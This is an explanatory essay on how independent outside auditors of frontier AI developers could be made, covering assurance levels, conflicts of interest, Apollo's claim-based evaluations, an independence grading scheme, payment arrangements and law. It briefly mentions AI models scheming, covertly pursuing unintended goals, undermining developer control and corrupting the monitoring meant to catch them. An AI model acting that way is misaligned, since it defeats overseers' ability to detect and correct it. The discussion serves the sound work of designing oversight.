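The new version had to drop "safest" because the test can't separate Alder 3 from Birch 2, and it is far too long for a headline. Alder Labs could shorten it to "lowest measured failure rate of five models in its price range, sixth of 11 overall" and print the rest directly underneath in type of the same size. It couldn't print the old claim in large type and the details at the bottom of the page, because the SEC wants disclosures about a rating to be at least as prominent as the rating.

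## What would make outside assessors more independent?

A developer can disclose every payment to its assessor and still have chosen that assessor for being lenient. Most proposals therefore go beyond disclosure, by limiting what else the assessor can sell to the developer or by letting someone else choose the assessor.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out one of the most detailed plans, under which outside auditors would use non-public information to check developers' safety and security claims, much as accountants check a company's books. The paper's contributors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would probably get more work if developers adopted the plan.

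### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence readers can place in an auditor's conclusion. The costs in the table are their rough estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor could conclude | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Three weeks of testing found no sign that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment |
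| 2, moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | The company's own tests gave the same results when repeated, and it followed its release rules for this model | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | The auditor can see every major training run, and computing records show no hidden ones above an agreed size | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
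| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Hardware checks and tamper-evident logs confirm that the company kept to agreed limits, even if it tried to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion |

They recommend level 1 for all leading models and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they considered levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible, though heavy investment might make both feasible in 2027.

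At level 1, the auditor mostly takes the company's word. In METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report, the reviewers likewise had to assume that Anthropic answered in good faith. Apollo's work at OpenAI has the length and some of the access that level 2 requires, but it is not a level 2 audit of OpenAI because Apollo is testing four claims about agreed models, while a level 2 auditor also looks at the company's wider practices.

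Auditors need to look beyond a single system because they can assess it correctly and still misjudge the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. A developer may guard its public model well while staff use a riskier one internally. A model that is safe in a chat window may become dangerous once it can use tools, and strong safeguards on the public service don't help if someone can steal the model from the training computers.

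The independence rules tighten at each level. A level 1 auditor must disclose conflicts of interest. At level 2, the auditor also needs several sources of income, published terms and waiting periods for staff who move to or from the developer. At level 3, someone other than the company under audit must provide the money. METR already meets this funding condition at Anthropic, but it doesn't have the level 3 right to examine anything it considers relevant.

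### Shares, fees and other business

Banning fees that depend on the result is the easiest rule to adopt, and OpenAI already follows it. Brundage and colleagues consider it insufficient, because assessors may still hope for more work or continued access. They would also bar lead auditors from holding shares in the developer and require the rest of the team to disclose theirs. Apollo's own conflict-of-interest rules go slightly further and bar anyone with a financial interest in an organisation from working on its evaluation.

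A limit on income from any one client is harder to set. Other professions commonly start to worry when one client provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. An AI assessor that divided its work equally among six developers would get about 17% from each, exceeding both thresholds even if it was as diversified as its market allowed. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher threshold, or that assessors could take other kinds of clients.

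Waiting periods also shrink the supply of experts, because many people who understand how a leading developer trains its models have recently worked for one. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting recent employees do narrow technical work under a lead auditor who has not worked for a developer recently. The lead auditor could then become a front for the former employee who did the real work. They accept this risk and suggest that requiring lead auditors to sign their findings would help.

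The prospect of being bought can tie an assessor to an AI company even without a share or a fee. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is a good sign for Goodfire's independence, but the owners of any assessor that might receive such an offer have a reason to stay on good terms with the likely buyer. A rule about current income wouldn't cover that.

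In an open letter in autumn 2026, evaluators opposed having other significant business with the laboratories they assess. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that this is directly relevant to Accenture, which runs a joint business group with Anthropic. The earlier auditor example shows why the rule matters, because extra consulting income made leniency profitable again even with a fairly high chance of exposure.

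Brundage and colleagues ask for strict boundaries between audit and consulting work, which might leave room for a firm like Accenture. But even if a boundary stops the evaluation team from discussing its findings with the sales team, the parent company can still lose sales if the evaluators find that Claude is unsafe, so the letter's rule is safer. The drawback is that firms with thousands of staff may prefer to keep their consulting income and leave evaluation to small non-profits. Evaluators may also compete with Accenture for this work, which gives them an interest in the rule but doesn't weaken the argument for it.

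### Standard terms

A developer that negotiates separately with each assessor can also offer the most access to the one it expects to give the most favourable assessment. Mother Jones criticised OpenAI for setting different terms for each of its four assessors, with very different amounts of time and access. Different work needs different access, but readers can't easily tell which differences have a technical reason.

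A common contract would give every assessor the same minimum rights. The first standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, whose founding members include METR, Transluce and SecureBio, is called AEF-1. It requires assessors to disclose possible conflicts of interest, bars payment that depends on results and lets assessors choose their own methods. Brundage and colleagues also propose a public tracker that would name each company's lead auditor and latest audit conclusions. Readers could then see whether a developer changed auditors after a bad report, as investors can with US companies.

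### Apollo's principles

On 30 September 2026, Apollo Research published *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*, which it describes as a framework centred on claims, with public reports of the results. Under this framework, the developer makes a specific claim, such as that its models haven't tried to undermine its control during internal use, and the assessor reports whether the evidence supports it.

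This limits a developer's ability to reinterpret a result later. It also addresses a practical problem described by Brundage and colleagues, that companies' safety claims are often too vague to verify. But dangers outside the list of claims may go unexamined, so it matters who writes the list. Apollo probably had a large say in OpenAI's list. On 1 October it published four claims that it thinks every safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) must make about scheming, which is when a model covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. OpenAI's later assessment also has four claims.

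Apollo had less success with access. The day before it published the principles, it argued that meaningful outside testing requires the same access an employee has. It said tests of a finished model couldn't have caught problems like the Hugging Face attack, which began earlier in development. In July, Apollo had proposed a "training-run assessment", in which an outsider examines unfinished versions of a model, the rewards it received in training and how the developer reacted to warning signs.

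Seven weeks after calling for employee-equivalent access, Apollo accepted considerably less. It called the pilot an ambitious first step towards broader rights, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Accepting less is defensible for an assessor that might otherwise see nothing. But it also suggests that an assessor's principles have little effect on a negotiation unless other assessors insist on the same ones.

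### Grading independence

In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) object to describing an auditor as simply independent or not. Their protocol covers audits of AI agents, including audits by other AI agents, and scores an audit from 0 to 3 on control (P), shared technology (S) and evidence (E).

| Score | P: who controls the auditor | S: what AI the two sides share | E: what kind of evidence the auditor has |
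|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review themselves | The same model, safeguards and tools | The system's own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | A different version of the model, with shared tools, safeguards or hosting | Logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | An outside organisation that the audited company hires and pays | A different model family, supplier and set of tools | Signed records that an outside witness can show nobody has changed |
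| 3 | An auditor that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No shared AI, or fixed checks that anyone can repeat | Records from secure hardware that proves which program made them |

The grade is the lowest of the three scores:

g = min(P, S, E)

Ghanem and Al-Bander use the lowest score as the grade because one weakness, which an average would hide, is enough to produce an undeserved pass. An auditor under the company's control can approve anything, and an honest auditor with falsified records can reach the wrong conclusion. For example, if a regulator appoints the auditor (3), but the auditor uses the audited company's own model (0) and the system's own account of events (0), the average is 1 but the grade is 0.

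The score for shared technology is the least familiar of the three. Two reviewers who each miss 10% of faults will both miss only 1% if their mistakes are unrelated. If the mistakes have a correlation of ρ, the share that both miss is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

where p is the share that each one misses. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an experiment in which nine AI judges from seven model families were worth only about two independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. At that level, both reviewers miss about 5% of faults. The second reviewer then catches only half of what the first one missed, instead of 90%. Those judges were grading text, so the figure may not carry over to audits.

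Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, wrote that the output of the AI agents the investigators relied on was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother Jones. If an assessor's agents run on the developer's own model, they may overlook the same things the model does.

### METR, Accenture and Apollo on this scale

Ghanem and Al-Bander designed the protocol for systems such as an agent that checks invoices, so applying it to whole developers goes beyond its intended use. The scores below assume that the assessors rely on ordinary company records without an outside witness.

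| Arrangement | Control | Shared technology | Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Between 2 and 3 | Up to 3 for checks by people, at most 1 for checks by undisclosed AI tools | 1 | At most 1 |
| Accenture at Anthropic | 2 | The same | 1 | At most 1 |
| Apollo at OpenAI | 2 if OpenAI pays, otherwise between 2 and 3 | The same | 1 | At most 1 |

All three get the same grade, mainly because each developer controls the records. Even very broad access doesn't raise the evidence score, since an assessor can read every file and still be unable to tell whether someone has changed one. OpenAI's formal confirmation of what employees tell Apollo wouldn't raise it either, because it is a company statement, not the kind of technical proof that would score 3.

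The most useful improvement under this scheme would be for Anthropic and OpenAI to sign their training and monitoring records as they create them and give an outsider a digital fingerprint of each. That would raise the evidence score to 2 without revealing any secrets. It would not help with records that a company never made or never showed. To address that, Ghanem and Al-Bander separately require each record to state what it covers and leaves out.

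METR doesn't fit the score for control. A 2 is for an auditor that the company hires and pays, but METR takes no fee. A 3 is for one that a third party appoints and pays, with access it can enforce, but Anthropic invited METR and could end the arrangement.

Separate scores for choice, payment and access would describe METR better but wouldn't necessarily improve its grade. If the lowest score still determined the grade, METR's low score for access would hold it down despite a high score for payment. This is partly fair, given how much METR depends on access. But METR has fewer reasons to be lenient than Accenture, and readers need to see that. The protocol requires auditors to publish all three scores as well as the grade, and the scores are more useful.

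The scale also leaves out business ties between assessors and the companies they assess, which are the open letter's main concern. Accenture would get a 2 for control whether or not it had a joint business with Anthropic. The scores don't reflect the right to publish either, which is one of the biggest differences between METR's terms and SecureBio's.

Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculated how many faults different audits would find. An outside firm with the best evidence and different technology from the audited agent's would find and report 77% of the faults that the agent had missed, in the category where the audit did worst. If a regulator appointed the firm, the share would rise to 86%. If the outside firm used the same model family as the agent, the share would fall to 9%.

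These figures come from a calculation, not from measurement. It assumes that a paid outside firm reports 90% of what it finds and a regulator's appointee reports all of it. If paying the auditor has a larger effect than that, as it may have had in Gujarat, changing who pays would matter more than these figures imply.

### Who should choose, and who should pay

Choosing and paying are separate powers, and a reform that changes only one of them may achieve little.

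| Arrangement | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays | What could still bias the assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company pays | The company | The company | Fear of losing the fee and access |
| Levy or pooled fund | The company or the fund | All developers together | Fear of losing access, if the company still chooses |
| Philanthropy | Usually the company, by invitation | Donors | Fear of losing access, and the donors' own interests |
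| Insurer | The insurer | The insurer | Little concern for losses it doesn't cover |
| State assessor | The government | Taxpayers | Political pressure |
| Assignment by a regulator | The regulator | The company or a fund | Influence of the industry over the regulator |

When the company being assessed pays, work can start at once without a new law. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, who argues that evaluators need "a viable business model". Charging fees is one such model. Philanthropy supports METR, but donors may lose interest, and few other assessors could raise as much.

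A levy would spread the cost of audits across developers, and the rate could be low. If developers with combined sales of $50 billion paid 0.01% of that into a fund, it would raise $5 million a year, enough for about five audits at level 2. But the levy would change little if developers still chose their own assessors, because a strict assessor could lose work whether the fund or the developer paid.

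Insurers have a direct interest in accuracy because they lose money when they misjudge a risk. Brundage and colleagues consider them natural clients for auditors. But an insurer that covers up to $100 million loses the same amount whether an accident costs $100 million or $10 billion, so it has little reason to pay for research on the larger accident. Brundage and colleagues expect insurance to work best for ordinary risks of using AI, and less well for the highly uncertain risks of developing the most advanced models.

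Government assessors don't depend on the developer for money. The UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding when Brundage and colleagues described it, and was considerably larger than METR or Apollo at the time. But if its access is voluntary, a company can refuse it. A government that wants AI companies to invest in the country may also prefer not to embarrass them.

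When a regulator assigns the assessor, a company loses its most direct way to punish an honest one. South Korea does this with financial auditors. Under a law it revised in 2017, after an accounting scandal at a large shipbuilder, most listed companies choose their own auditor for six years, and the regulator then assigns one for the next three. The company still pays the assigned auditor but can't replace it with a more lenient one. The auditor it chose earlier also knows that an auditor the company didn't choose will soon examine the same accounts.

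South Korea's experience shows that a regulator can assign auditors across a whole stock market, even when clients pay the fees. Companies have complained that assigned auditors charge more, as expected when companies can't shop around. The scheme provides less evidence of how much assignment alone improves an audit. The Gujarat experiment doesn't settle this either, because it also changed the fees and added repeat checks.

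The Korean regulator can also choose from many accounting firms that all apply the same rules, while an AI regulator might have only three or four qualified assessors. Assignment would still prevent a developer from picking the most lenient one, but every assessor would assess every developer again within a few years. South Korea's auditors fit the independence scale as badly as METR does, because a third party appoints them but the client pays them.

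Brundage and colleagues don't recommend any one way of paying assessors, since there is little evidence on the alternatives, but they wanted progress towards one by the end of 2026. In October, CNBC reported that nobody had settled how to fund the evaluators, how much access they would get or whom they would report to.

### Licensed verifiers and the body above them

Another approach is to let companies choose their assessors, but only from those licensed by the government. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has proposed a market of this kind. The government would set the required result, such as a maximum level of risk, and private organisations would compete to find the best way of achieving it. The non-profit Fathom supports a similar system of "independent verification organisations", in which developers would volunteer for verification and get some legal protection in return.

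Licensed private verifiers can move faster than a government because they can pay more and update their tests whenever a new model appears. But they could compete for business by being lenient. If one of ten verifiers is lenient, it would get about a tenth of the developers under random assignment, but could get all of them if developers choose their own verifier. The threat of losing the licence has to outweigh the extra business, so the system depends on how closely the government monitors verifiers.

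Assessors' independence matters more if passing an audit gives a developer legal protection, because people harmed by its model might then find it harder to sue. Brundage and colleagues warn that broad protection in return for shallow audits by unqualified auditors would leave almost everyone worse off. They think the case for protection is strongest when users deliberately misuse a model in ways that even the best precautions couldn't plausibly have prevented.

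Brundage and colleagues also propose a body to oversee auditors, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States set up after the Enron scandal. The AI version would set standards, accredit auditors and inspect their work, and could fine them or withdraw their accreditation. It could inspect an audit by giving a second auditor the same access and checking whether both reached the same conclusion. This would show whether a lenient verdict came from the evidence or from the assessor, but nobody does it routinely for AI assessments.

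The overseer could itself come under the industry's influence. AI companies and audit firms employ most of the people who understand the work, and the overseer's staff might hope to work for them later. Brundage and colleagues propose that the overseer get its money from several sources and have a board that more than one government helps appoint, with many members from outside both industries. These measures make it harder for one company or country to take control, but they don't give the overseer its own experts, whom it would need to judge a difficult audit.

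### Few experts, fast releases and guarded secrets

Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialised non-profits and government institutes had only a few hundred people assessing the most advanced AI full-time. A level 3 audit might involve roughly three separate teams of six for each developer, so auditing nine developers would take 162 people, perhaps half of those available. Rules that exclude former employees, shareholders and firms with other business would leave even fewer. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academic researchers, who have many of the necessary skills and fewer ties to developers.

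Independence also can't make up for weak tests. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very difficult to know whether results are informative outside the exact setting of the test. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher who studies evaluation, told NPR that results become less certain when assessors test systems of several agents rather than a single model. A fully independent assessor could therefore be confident in a wrong conclusion. When tests are this uncertain, publishing several assessors' conclusions may be more useful than searching for one assessor with no ties.

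Developers also release models faster than auditors can examine them. A three-month audit of Fable 5.1 that began on release day would have ended after Anthropic replaced the model. Choosing an assessor through a regulator would add time. Brundage and colleagues propose keeping an auditor in place to examine slow-changing matters, such as management, about once a year and to review new models when they appear. The auditor would state the conditions each conclusion depends on, and the conclusion would lapse when those conditions changed. This reduces delay, but an auditor may become friendly with the client over a long relationship, which is one reason other industries rotate auditors.

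The security objection is serious, because a thief who copied a model could run it without safeguards. More assessors mean more people who could leak something or become targets for spies. Other industries manage this risk with small teams that work on site and can't take documents away. Researchers have also tested software that lets an assessor and a developer work together without revealing everything to each other. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute took part in the trial, but it covered only small systems that weren't in commercial use.

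Developers may also share less with an assessor they didn't choose. METR's broad access depends partly on Anthropic's trust, whereas a company could give an assessor sent by the regulator only the documents the law required. An assessor who sees little isn't much use to readers, even if independent.

If a client withholds evidence without a good reason, a financial auditor can partly counter this by saying so in the report and refusing to give a clean opinion. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to draw similarly unfavourable conclusions from an unjustified refusal, with a fair way to settle disputes. A company would then have a reason to open its files even to an auditor it disliked.

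Employees who talk to assessors also need protection. Mikita Balesni, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed, wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones for messages to outsiders, according to CNBC. OpenAI disputes the researchers' account. Even so, an assessor who is allowed to interview anyone will learn little if employees are afraid to answer. Brundage and colleagues include protected channels for whistleblowers among the safeguards for the highest levels of assurance, but employees' fear of speaking is already a problem at the lower levels.

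### What the law requires

The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary and lets each company choose its own assessor. NPR reported that the accord signalled no government regulation for now.

California's SB 53 was the first major US statute on advanced AI. As enacted in 2025, it requires large developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to report how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model. It doesn't define independence or require developers to hire an evaluator. New York's RAISE Act also relies mainly on published safety policies and incident reports. Brundage and colleagues observed in January 2026 that existing rules generally require companies to have a safety policy but contain few standards for what it must achieve. An auditor could check whether a developer had followed its own policy, even if the policy was weak.

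The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further. Signing is voluntary, but developers that sign and comply are presumed to be meeting their duties under the EU's AI Act. In return, they must get independent outside evaluations, including after a model goes on sale, unless they can't find qualified assessors. That exception is reasonable while assessors are scarce, but a reluctant developer could use it as an excuse. The developer also chooses the assessors, since it is responsible for finding them. Meta and the Chinese developers hadn't signed when Brundage and colleagues described the code.

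The European Commission can also act without the developer's consent. Since August 2026, it has been able to evaluate a general-purpose model under the AI Act, or appoint outside experts to do so. The Act requires those experts to be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, and the Commission can fine a developer that refuses access. An expert appointed and paid by the Commission would therefore meet the conditions for a 3 on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale of control, conditions that neither METR nor Accenture meets at Anthropic.
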